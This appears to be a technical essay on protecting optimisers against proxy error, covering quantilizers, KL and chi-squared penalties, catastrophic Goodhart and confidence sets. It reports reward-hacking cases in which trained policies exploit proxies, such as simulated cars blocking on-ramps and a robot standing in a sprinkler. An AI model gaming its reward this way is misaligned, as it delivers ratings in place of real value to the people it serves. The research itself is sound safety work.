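### Weak optimisers as maximisers with fewer choices

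A quantilizer with a fixed q also has a description that doesn't mention uncertainty. It maximises μ(U) over the lotteries that satisfy μ(x) ≤ ν(x)/q for every x. Appel's "Crappy Optimizer Theorem" extends this kind of description to many other weak optimisers. An optimiser's score on a function f is the expected value, under f, of what it chooses when f is its objective. The theorem concerns optimisers whose scores meet four conditions:

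- Adding a constant to f adds the same constant to the score.
- Multiplying f by a non-negative number multiplies the score by that number.
- The score on f + g is at most the score on f plus the score on g.
- If f is never positive, neither is the score.

The scores meet these conditions exactly when there is a closed, convex set of lotteries Ψ such that the score on every f is the maximum of μ(f) over μ in Ψ. Such an optimiser gets the same scores as an ordinary maximiser that can choose only from Ψ.

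For a quantilizer with q = 1/2 and four equally likely answers, Ψ contains every lottery that gives no answer a probability above 1/2. The quantilizer scores 8 on both (10, 6, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 6, 10), and 10 on their sum, (10, 8, 8, 10). The score on the sum is less than 8 + 8 = 16 because the same lottery has to be used for both functions.

One direction of the theorem is easy to check because a maximum of expected values always meets the four conditions. The other direction uses the separating hyperplane theorem, like the proof that infrafunctions correspond to sets of utility functions. The third and fourth conditions ensure that raising f never lowers the score, so for each f there are non-negative weights on the options that make the weighted sum of f equal its score, while the weighted sum of any other function is at most that function's score. The condition on constants makes the weights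 add up to one, so they form a lottery.

Many familiar procedures fail the conditions. Softmax, with its exponential weights, scores about 0.73 on the function (1, 0) but 1.76 on (2, 0), more than twice as much. Hill climbing, which moves to a neighbouring option as long as that is an improvement, fails the third condition. For example, a search might start at the first of three answers in a row. On (0, −1, 10) it stays there and scores 0. On (0, 2, 1) it moves one place and scores 2. On the sum of the two functions, (0, 1, 11), it reaches the third answer and scores 11. Companies train assistants by a form of hill climbing, so the theorem may not describe their optimisers well. Appel advises readers to work out how their favourite procedure violates the assumptions.

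The rule that plans for the worst case at a fixed ε fails as well. At p = 1 and ε = 2.5, it gives each of the top two answers half the time and has an expected proxy score of 8. If we triple the proxy scores but leave ε alone, the error is smaller relative to the differences between answers, so the rule switches to the top answer alone and scores 30, rather than the 24 it would get from the even split. A designer who fixes ε therefore has to restate it whenever the proxy's units change, while fixing q gives the same behaviour in any units.

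Meeting the four conditions doesn't make an optimiser safe. An ordinary maximiser meets them, with Ψ containing every lottery, and so does a program that gives the same disastrous answer whatever its objective. The quantilizer's guarantee comes from its cap, which excludes lotteries that make some option much more likely than under ν.

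## When do penalties on distance from a reference policy protect against proxy error?

Companies that train assistants from human feedback usually use a penalty rather than a quantilizer. They train the assistant to maximise its predicted rating minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a single question, it is a probability distribution over answers, so the reference policy is the reference distribution ν.

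### Two ways to measure distance

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x) log(μ(x)/ν(x)),

which comes out in nats when the logarithm is natural. The chi-squared divergence, which appeared in the Lp ball theorem at p = 2, is

χ²(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x)²/ν(x) − 1.

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are both zero when μ equals ν and infinite when μ includes an answer that never occurs under ν. They differ most on answers that are rare under ν. If a policy always gives an answer that ν produces once in a million draws, its KL divergence is only 13.8, while its chi-squared divergence is 999,999.

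The penalised objective is

μ(U) − KL(μ‖ν)/β,

where U is again whatever function the optimiser receives, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to ν(x)exp(βU(x)). If ν is uniform, this is softmax. For four equally likely answers with scores of 10, 6, 2 and 0 and β = 0.5, the probabilities are about 86%, 12%, 1.6% and 0.6%.

### What uncertainty makes an agent softmax?

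Appel left this question open, but convex duality answers it. The penalised objective is the worst-case expected value over every V that satisfies

E_ν[exp(β(U − V))] ≤ 1,

where E_ν is the average under ν. To see why, write c = U − V for the overestimate. For any lottery μ,

log E_ν[exp(βc)] ≥ log Σ μ(x) · (ν(x)/μ(x)) · exp(βc(x)) ≥ βμ(c) − KL(μ‖ν).

The middle sum covers only the answers that μ gives. The second step is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If the condition holds, the left side is at most zero, so μ(c) is at most KL(μ‖ν)/β. The error c(x) = log(μ(x)/ν(x))/β reaches this limit, and it satisfies the condition because the average of μ(x)/ν(x) under ν is 1. (Where μ(x) is zero, c can fall without limit.)

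In the example, the softmax lottery has a floor of 7.52. The worst V makes every answer worth 7.52, so no other lottery would do better under it. The top answer is then worth 2.48 points less than its rating, but the other three are worth more than theirs. This offset reflects a strong assumption in the condition. By Jensen's inequality again, an error that satisfies the condition can't be positive on average under ν, so the proxy must not overrate ordinary answers overall.

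A company that can't assume this can still use the inequality. For any error at all,

μ(V) ≥ μ(U) − KL(μ‖ν)/β − K, where K = log E_ν[exp(βc)]/β.

The constant K doesn't affect which lottery is best, but it lowers the floor. Suppose the errors under ν are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then K is βσ²/2, and with the β that gives the tightest bound, a policy's average overestimate at a given KL divergence is at most σ√(2KL). For example, picking the largest of 1,000 such errors has a KL divergence of about 5.9, which gives a bound of 3.44σ. The actual average overestimate is 3.24σ.

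### Earlier versions of the duality

Reinforcement-learning researchers knew versions of this result before Appel asked the question. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe a penalised agent as playing against an imagined adversary that lowers its rewards. They work out which rewards the adversary can choose under KL and a wider family of divergences, and their formula for KL leads directly to the condition above. They credit Ortega and Lee (2014) with deriving the worst-case reward for KL in a single decision, and Husain and colleagues (2021) with an analysis that covers any convex penalty but doesn't explicitly describe the set of rewards the adversary can choose from.

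Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of this result for agents that receive an entropy bonus, −Σ μ(x) log μ(x), instead of a penalty for leaving a reference. Their theorem equates expected reward plus entropy with the worst case over a set of rewards r̃. For a single decision, the set contains every r̃ for which log Σ exp(r(x) − r̃(x)) is at most some positive ε. By the inequality above, the worst case is the expected reward plus entropy, minus ε. Exact equality would therefore require ε = 0, but the constant doesn't change the best policy.

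The entropy version is less useful as a floor. If two answers are both worth 0 and rated 0, an even mixture of them has an entropy of 0.69, so it scores 0.69 despite being worth 0. Eysenbach and Levine note that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it is trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues avoid this conclusion by using divergence from a reference whose probabilities add up to one. The mixture then scores 0, and V = U always belongs to the set.

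In multi-step tasks, Eysenbach and Levine's uncertainty set also depends on which states the policy visits, but an infrafunction requires a fixed set. Treating each complete answer as one option avoids this problem.

A softmax policy is not by itself evidence of sensible caution. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that an entropy-seeking agent can reproduce the solution to any robust-reward problem, given the right reward function. But that function is the logarithm of the solution's probabilities, so constructing it requires solving the robust problem first.

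### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantee depends on K, which can be infinite. An error has a heavy upper tail if, for every a > 0, exp(at) times the probability of an error above t grows without limit as t increases. For such an error c, E_ν[exp(βc)] is infinite for every β, because it is at least exp(βt) times the probability that c exceeds t. The true utility then lies outside the uncertainty set however much the company raises K, so the guarantee provides no protection.

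*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the failure is real and not only a gap in the proof. For any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean under ν, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The policy does this by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1, and the policy raises that probability to 10/t at one large t without changing anything else. The average error is then above 10 however large that t is, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows.

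| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error under ν | Chance under the new policy | Increase in average error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The policy gains the same 15 points at each threshold, while the KL penalty almost disappears. A number larger than 10 would make the gain larger. With such errors, the penalised objective has no maximum, whatever the value of β.

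The theorem applies to language models because a model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the rating depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over texts therefore corresponds to some rule for choosing the next token. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V has a light tail, its average under the policy approaches its average under ν as the KL divergence goes to zero. The rating can then grow without limit while the answers become no better than the original model's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

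The chi-squared divergence grows rapidly in the table, so penalising it would discourage this policy. The penalty requires the error to have finite variance under ν, which is a weaker condition than KL needs. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², its variance is infinite and the chi-squared penalty fails too. A quantilizer's cap still works in that case, because it needs only a finite average error.

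### Light tails and independence

Heavy tails are less of a problem if V has them and the error doesn't. *Catastrophic Goodhart* developed from the model in the regressional case, U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. In that model, the optimiser draws from ν and keeps only answers with U above a threshold t, so it is a quantilizer whose q shrinks to zero as t rises.

If the true value V and the error X are both normal with standard deviation 1, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to be an even split as to come entirely from one part. Highly rated answers therefore have some true value. If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), a total of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come entirely from one part as from an even split. Which part it comes from depends on which has the heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X has a sufficiently heavier tail than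 V, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to its average under ν. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

The KL-penalised optimiser behaves similarly. Because exp(βU) is exp(βV) times exp(βX), and V and X are independent, the optimiser reweights V as though X didn't exist. If V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3, β = 2 raises the average true value by 2 points and the average error by 18. The proxy overstates the improvement tenfold, but further optimisation still increases the average true value.

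This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Kosoy, who proposed coarsening in a 2024 review, objected there that a proxy usually goes wrong by behaving differently in different domains. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more smiling dummies than people. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still be misled by one written to manipulate experts.

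An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how fragile the good case is. Let the true value V be normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Let the error X be normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The ratings are more accurate than if X always had a standard deviation of 2, because the best answers now have no error. Yet almost every very high rating now belongs to a mediocre answer, since a large error is far more likely than an equally large V. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of answers rated above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because a mediocre answer near the top of its range needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. Either limit is finite, whereas with independent errors the average would grow without bound.

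The word "catastrophic" may also mislead. In this model, optimisation leaves the true value at the reference policy's level, because an independent error does not favour bad answers. Errors that depend on V can push the true value far below that level, as with the twenty-page answer.

### The tails of actual reward models

A reward model is the fitted function that predicts ratings (F in the running example). Kwa and colleagues examined a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous because one outlier could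 indicate a heavy tail.

Random samples provide little information about extremes, so they also searched for token strings that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Selecting the top one in 630,000 ordinary texts has the same KL divergence, and the team notes that this would raise the score far more.

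This is mildly reassuring about the kind of cheating in the table that incurs only a small penalty. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and it measured the tail of the score rather than of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed score strong evidence of a light-tailed error, because two heavy tails would rarely cancel. They also think the errors are probably not independent of true value, which would explain why other researchers have seen answers get worse under heavy optimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

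Bounding the reward has been suggested as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. This stops the average rating from growing without limit, but the duality depends on U − V, the amount by which the rating overestimates the true value. If no rating exceeds 10 but some answers do a million points of harm, the overestimate can still be huge. Bounding can also introduce its own error. For example, a trading program whose reward caps the penalty for losses is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

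### Correlation and the chi-squared bound

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a correlation between proxy and true utility over what the reference policy does, which is evidence a company could more easily have. A proxy is r-correlated if this correlation is r, with r above zero. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. This definition excludes proxies that lack a positive correlation with true utility, and it doesn't count a small improvement over the reference policy as hacking.

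One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. A policy optimised for average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

To state their bound, rescale both functions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under ν, and call the results u and v. Then for any μ that gives only options that occur under ν,

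μ(v) ≥ [μ(u) − √(1 − r²) · √χ²(μ‖ν)] / r.

The left side is the improvement in true value over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The proof uses the difference u − rv, which under ν has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality at p = 2, limits the average of this difference under μ to √(1 − r²) times √χ².

This is the L2 ball again. The function rv lies within √(1 − r²) of u, so a lower correlation means a larger ball. Appel's penalty for that ball was ε√(1 + χ²), but the penalty here has no 1 under the root because the error averages zero under ν. Imitating the reference policy therefore carries no penalty.

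Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the bound with the exact worst case over every true utility that has correlation r with the proxy:

rμ(u) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − μ(u)²).

The result follows from writing v = ru + √(1 − r²)w, where w is uncorrelated with u under ν. The policy's departure from ν has total size √χ². The component along u has size μ(u), and its effect on true value is known. Only the remaining component can lower true value through w.

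For the four answers with scores of 10, 6, 2 and 0 and a correlation of 0.5, the two formulas give the following improvements in true value.

| Lottery | Proxy improvement | √χ² | Laidlaw bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | 1.43 | 1.73 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Top two equally | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| In proportion to score | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The last lottery gives the answers probabilities of 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 0. It differs from ν only in the direction of u, so w doesn't affect the result, and the true value improves by exactly 0.43 standard deviations whatever V is. Always giving the top answer might do worse than the reference policy.

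Liu and colleagues' exact formula is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but the two are positive for the same policies, namely those with μ(u) > √(1 − r²) · √χ². Both therefore certify the same policies as improvements. The exact formula gives a better estimate of the size of the improvement, which can change the policy an optimiser picks.

Both formulas use the correlation over all of ν, including its rare answers. Suppose ratings are perfect, with a standard deviation of 1, except on the earlier one-in-a-million answer, which they overrate by 1,000 points. That answer doubles the variance of V and lowers the true correlation to about 0.71. But a sample of 10,000 answers would miss it 99% of the time and show a correlation of 1.

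### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings: traffic control, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, training a chatbot on a learned reward, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the insulin task, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. In the tomato task, it rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

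A penalty can apply either to changes in the actions a policy takes in each state or to changes in its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each combination of state and action. The difference matters in long tasks. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference each time stays close to it in its actions, but can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

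| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

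Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference. Penalising differences in occupancy worked clearly better than penalising differences in actions in the insulin and tomato tasks. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. For the chatbot, where the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, the gap of 0.13 between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each state.

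The table also shows each method under favourable conditions, because it uses the penalty strength that gave that method the highest true reward. A company that can't observe V can't choose the strength this way. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the team didn't train on it directly because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation and a 2026 follow-up

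In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared preference optimisation. Like direct preference optimisation, it fits the policy to comparisons between answers without training a separate reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as an alternative to KL with a firmer theoretical basis, though they say its support is mainly theoretical rather than experimental.

Such methods treat the change in an answer's probability as an implicit rating. With a KL penalty, rearranging the softmax formula gives

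U(x) = log(μ(x)/ν(x))/β + constant.

An answer can therefore become 1,000 times as likely as under ν if its rating is only 6.9/β higher than that of an answer whose probability hasn't changed. If the penalty is χ²/(2β) instead, the logarithm disappears, and the same change needs a lead of 999/β. Limited data can more easily produce a spurious lead of 6.9/β than one of 999/β, so the chi-squared penalty is less likely to favour answers that the data barely cover.

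Liu and colleagues tested their exact worst case in the same five settings as Laidlaw and colleagues. They report better worst-case returns than the earlier method, with competitive true rewards. They also found that the earlier method's policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached, which in theory should carry an infinite penalty. This happened because the method uses a neural network to estimate the ratio μ(x)/ν(x), and the original training schedule gave the network too few updates to estimate it accurately. Training the network for longer made the earlier method more robust as well.

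Liu and colleagues leave runs that entered such unvisited situations out of their worst-case figures, and report separately how often this happened. The figures therefore omit the cases where the theory allows unlimited loss. They also chose r by searching for the value with the best worst-case return, since they know of no principled way to set it. This choice is hard to justify because, for a policy with a positive proxy improvement, the calculated floor always rises with r, so a high floor isn't evidence that the assumed correlation is real.

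A second version of their method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This assumption rules out many far-fetched worst cases, and the weights under which a policy scores worst show which features it neglects. This version's advantage shrank when the test reward included features missing in training, as one would expect from Neth's argument about omitted goods.

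### How far from the reference can a policy safely go?

Suppose the ratings of ordinary answers are normally distributed, and the company wants a quantilizer that is certain to be at least as good as the reference policy. The correlation r must then be high enough that μ(u) > √(1 − r²) · √χ².

| Fraction q | Proxy improvement | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
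| 1/10 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.37 | 31.6 | 0.994 |

As the selected fraction q falls, the improvement in rating grows slowly, while √χ² grows roughly as 1/√q. So a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can be good enough for selecting the top tenth of answers but not the top hundredth. The worst case is a form of extremal Goodhart that affects only the highest-rated answers.

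For any correlation r between 0 and 1 of the proxy with the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which another policy beats the reference policy on both rewards. Yet their bound is never above zero in these cases, so it can't certify any improvement. Part of the variation in reward comes from the starting state, which the agent can't choose. An assistant similarly can't choose its questions. If ratings track true value mainly because some questions are easier than others, a high overall correlation may be little help in choosing an answer.

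A weak reference policy therefore limits what the company can safely gain. Suppose the original model gives an outstanding answer once in a billion attempts, and the company wants it half the time. √χ² is then about 15,800, and even with a correlation of 0.99 the penalty is over 2,200 standard deviations of the rating. The KL divergence is only 9.7 nats, and if errors are normal, the average overestimate is at most 4.4 of their standard deviations. But making an equally rare terrible answer just as frequent would give the same KL divergence. A KL penalty that permits the outstanding answer is therefore justified only if the errors have light tails, and ordinary answers give little evidence about that. When the reference policy is already close to the best available, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound also keeps the trained policy close to the best. With a poor reference, the company needs better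 coverage of good answers or stronger evidence about how its ratings fail on unusual ones.

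## Can an agent learn the right uncertainty set?

The company's most obvious source for the uncertainty set is the ratings it already has. It can keep every function that fits them acceptably well, rather than only the one that fits best. Statisticians call the result a confidence set, because they choose the tolerance so that the set contains the true function with a stated probability, such as 95%.

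### A confidence set for a linear utility

Suppose the company describes each answer x by a few numerical features, φ(x), and assumes that its utility is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(x). Least squares gives θ̂, the weights that fit the ratings best. The company also computes a data matrix, written Σ (here a matrix and not a summation sign), by adding up φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all the rated answers. The matrix records how much evidence the ratings provide about each combination of features. The confidence set contains every θ with

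(θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

These weights form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. It is narrow in the directions that the rated answers covered well and long in the others. A larger β gives a larger set and more confidence that the true weights are in it.

A lottery's expected utility depends only on its average features, m = μ(φ). Its worst case over the ellipsoid is

Φ(μ) = θ̂·m − β√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m).

To see why, write θ = θ̂ − e, so that the estimate overstates the lottery's value by e·m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

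e·m ≤ √(eᵀΣe) · √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) ≤ β√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m),

and the error e = βΣ⁻¹m/√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) reaches this limit. The first term of Φ is the ordinary point estimate, which is linear in μ. The second term subtracts a measure of length, which makes Φ concave. If the features are continuous, so is Φ, and it is therefore an infrafunction.

The set must give a valid lower bound for every lottery at once. If the company instead calculated a separate 95% lower bound for each of a thousand answers, about fifty would be too high, and a search for the highest bound would favour them. The ellipsoid restricts θ itself, so if it contains the true weights, no lottery scores above its true value, however many the optimiser compares. This requires a wider margin. With normal errors, a one-sided 95% bound for a single answer is 1.64 standard errors below the estimate, while the ellipsoid's bound is 2.45 below with two features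 and about 11 below with a hundred.

### How caution shrinks as ratings accumulate

The example of overlong answers shows the construction at work. An answer d pages long is worth d − 0.1d², and this time the company fits a curve with two features, d and d². It collects n ratings, half of them for half-page answers and half for one-page answers. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, then β = 1 gives about 96% confidence. The margin that Φ subtracts at length d is

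β√(34d² − 72d³ + 40d⁴) / √n.

With a hundred ratings, this is 0.14 at one page, 13 at five pages and 242 at twenty pages. To isolate the effect of caution, suppose the fitted curve equals the true one. The best length is then five pages, with a value of 2.5, and the cautious optimiser's choice approaches that length as ratings accumulate.

| Ratings | Pages chosen | Guaranteed value | True value |
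|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 1.15 | 1.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.24 | 1.71 | 2.19 |
| 100,000 | 4.24 | 2.16 | 2.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.73 | 2.38 | 2.49 |

Mixing lengths does not help the optimiser here, because it raises the average of d² for a given average length, which lowers the estimated value and widens the margin.

In practice the fitted curve will be wrong too. With a hundred ratings and normal errors, it is still rising at twenty pages about 38% of the time. If twenty pages is the limit, an optimiser that maximises the fitted curve then writes all twenty, and they are worth −20. An empty answer scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the cautious optimiser never chooses an answer whose worst-case score is below 0. Its answer is worth at least 0 whenever the set contains the true curve.

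The table also shows how inefficient it is to learn about long answers from short ones. A hundred ratings, half for five-page answers and half for ten-page answers, would give a margin of 0.14 at five pages. The company would need nearly a million ratings of short answers to match that.

### What the data must cover

A cautious optimiser's regret against a lottery μ is at most the amount by which Φ undervalues μ. For the ellipsoid, this amount is at most

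2β√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m),

because the estimate may be too low by one margin and Φ subtracts another. The bound contains only the features of the comparison lottery, so it is enough for the data to cover the best lottery well.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove this for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past actions. They split the agent's loss into its overestimate of the policy it chose, its underestimate of the best policy, and any failure to maximise the estimates. The overestimate, which they call "spurious correlation", is a form of the optimiser's curse.

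For example, suppose the record contains one trial of action A, which gave a reward of 2.5, and a hundred trials of action B, which gave an average reward of 1. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, subtracting three standard errors leaves −0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so the agent picks B.

Jin and colleagues extend this correction to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action and subtracts a penalty large enough, with high probability, to cover the estimation error everywhere. The agent's loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features and the record covers that path well, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case,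 except by factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. Their result doesn't require the record to cover every action, whereas much of the earlier theory did.

Their penalty applies to each action separately, so it corresponds to the option-by-option minimum and gives no reason to randomise. The ellipsoid's penalty applies to the average features of a lottery and can be smaller. If two answers have unrelated features and a hundred ratings each, the penalty is β/10 for either answer alone but about β/14 for an even mixture, because one set of weights is unlikely to be wrong about both.

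### Learning from comparisons

Companies often ask raters which of two answers they prefer, because people find this easier than giving a score. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, build a confidence ellipsoid from such data. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

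exp(V(a)) / [exp(V(a)) + exp(V(b))].

The data matrix is now a sum of products of feature differences, since a comparison gives no information about features that both answers share. The radius of the ellipsoid shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for ratings.

However, the guaranteed radius can start out very large. If the utilities of two answers may differ by up to R, the radius is proportional to 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), which is about 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. When one answer is far better than another, nearly every rater prefers it, so comparing them gives little information about the size of the gap.

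Comparisons leave the zero of the utility scale arbitrary, so the worst case again needs a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues supply one by subtracting a reference vector from every answer's features, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

They also construct a case where the point estimate keeps failing no matter how much data arrives. The case has four answers and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

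| Answer | Features | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between A and B and a single comparison between B and C. The rater in that single comparison prefers B, the worse answer, about 27% of the time. When this happens, the best-fitting weight on the first feature is positive, so an optimiser that trusts the fit picks A or B and loses at least 1 point. Further comparisons between A and B can't correct the mistake, because both have the first feature. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27 for any n. (The bound in the paper is a more conservative 0.1.)

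The cautious optimiser's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A and B depend on a weight that only one comparison gives evidence about, so their penalties are large. D's penalty is small, even though no rater compared D with anything, because its only feature is the one that distinguishes A from B, and the data contain n − 1 comparisons about that feature.

D is a safe choice only if utility is a weighted sum of these features. For nonlinear utilities, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has a term that depends on the curvature and doesn't vanish as data accumulate. They also note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network reward model. They suggest several approximations, including a penalty for leaving the original policy, and regard their analysis as a theoretical reason for using that penalty.

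### Setting the quantile from fresh ratings

A quantilizer needs less information than an ellipsoid. The company has to know only ε, a limit on the average proxy error over ordinary answers. A generalisation bound provides this kind of limit, because it is an upper bound on a fitted model's average error on new examples from its training distribution. The simplest way to obtain one is to draw new answers from ν, collect ratings not used in the fitting, and allow for sampling error.

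The limit then determines the fraction q. By the Lp ball theorem at p = 1, the score threshold b is the value at which the average of max(F − b, 0) under ν equals ε. If scores are normally distributed under ν, this gives the following limits, in standard deviations of the score.

| Fraction q | Largest average error that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 1/10 | 0.047 |
| 1/100 | 0.0034 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.00028 |

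Bounding F's error tightly takes many ratings. Suppose the company collects 1,000 fresh ratings and every one matches F exactly. With 95% confidence, it can conclude only that F is wrong about fewer than 0.3% of ordinary answers. If F could overrate the answers it gets wrong by up to 10 standard deviations, ε is 0.03, which justifies sampling from about the top 7%. To justify sampling from the top 1%, the company would need nearly 9,000 ratings that all match F.

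A refinement uses a model that predicts a probability distribution for each answer's value. The generalisation bound then limits how improbable the true values are, on average, under the model's predictions. Suppose the prediction for answer x is normal with mean F(x) and standard deviation s(x). The uncertainty set contains every V for which the average of (F − V)²/s² under ν is within some limit, and the best lottery is proportional to

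ν(x) · max(F(x) − b, 0) / s(x)².

This is the p = 2 rule from the Lp ball theorem, adjusted for reliability. If two answers are equally common and have the same F, the one with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter as much probability. Unlike a quantilizer, this rule gives the highest-scoring answers little probability when their estimates are especially uncertain.

One objection is that generalisation bounds hold only for the training distribution, and optimisation moves the agent away from it. The quantilizer's cap partly addresses this by limiting growth in the average error to a factor of at most 1/q. But the cap doesn't help if ν changes. For example, a test on last year's questions doesn't limit the error on questions about a drug that came out this year. ε also still needs an allowance for the raters' mistakes.

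### What infra-Bayesian learning theory proves

All these methods learn from a fixed dataset. Infra-Bayesian learning theory studies agents that keep learning while they act, but its results so far mostly concern cases where the environment is uncertain and the agent already knows how to calculate its reward.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) considers an agent that repeatedly picks an action, observes an outcome and calculates its reward from the two. Each of its models assigns a convex set of probability distributions to every action. In each round, nature may choose any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which model is true, but at least one must be. Its regret is the best reward that a true model guarantees minus the reward it actually gets.

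Low regret is a demanding standard. Suppose an agent can guarantee an average reward of 0.4 under one model and 0.7 under another, and the environment satisfies both. An agent with low regret must eventually average about 0.7 or more, so it can't keep following a cautious policy that earns only 0.4.

Appel and Kosoy's method resembles a prediction market. Each model has an imaginary bettor that profits if the model is true and the agent's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts predict more reward than the agent receives. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. For a linear version of the problem and for tasks with finitely many states and actions, total regret over T rounds then grows roughly as √T, so average regret per round goes to zero. The best earlier bound for the finite tasks grew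 as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy don't provide a computationally efficient algorithm.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is unsure what is good, because such an agent may never observe anything that reveals V. The company could treat each rating as the reward, but the theorem would then limit only the loss in ratings. Nature also chooses a distribution separately for each action, so within a single model the worst case is the option-by-option minimum.

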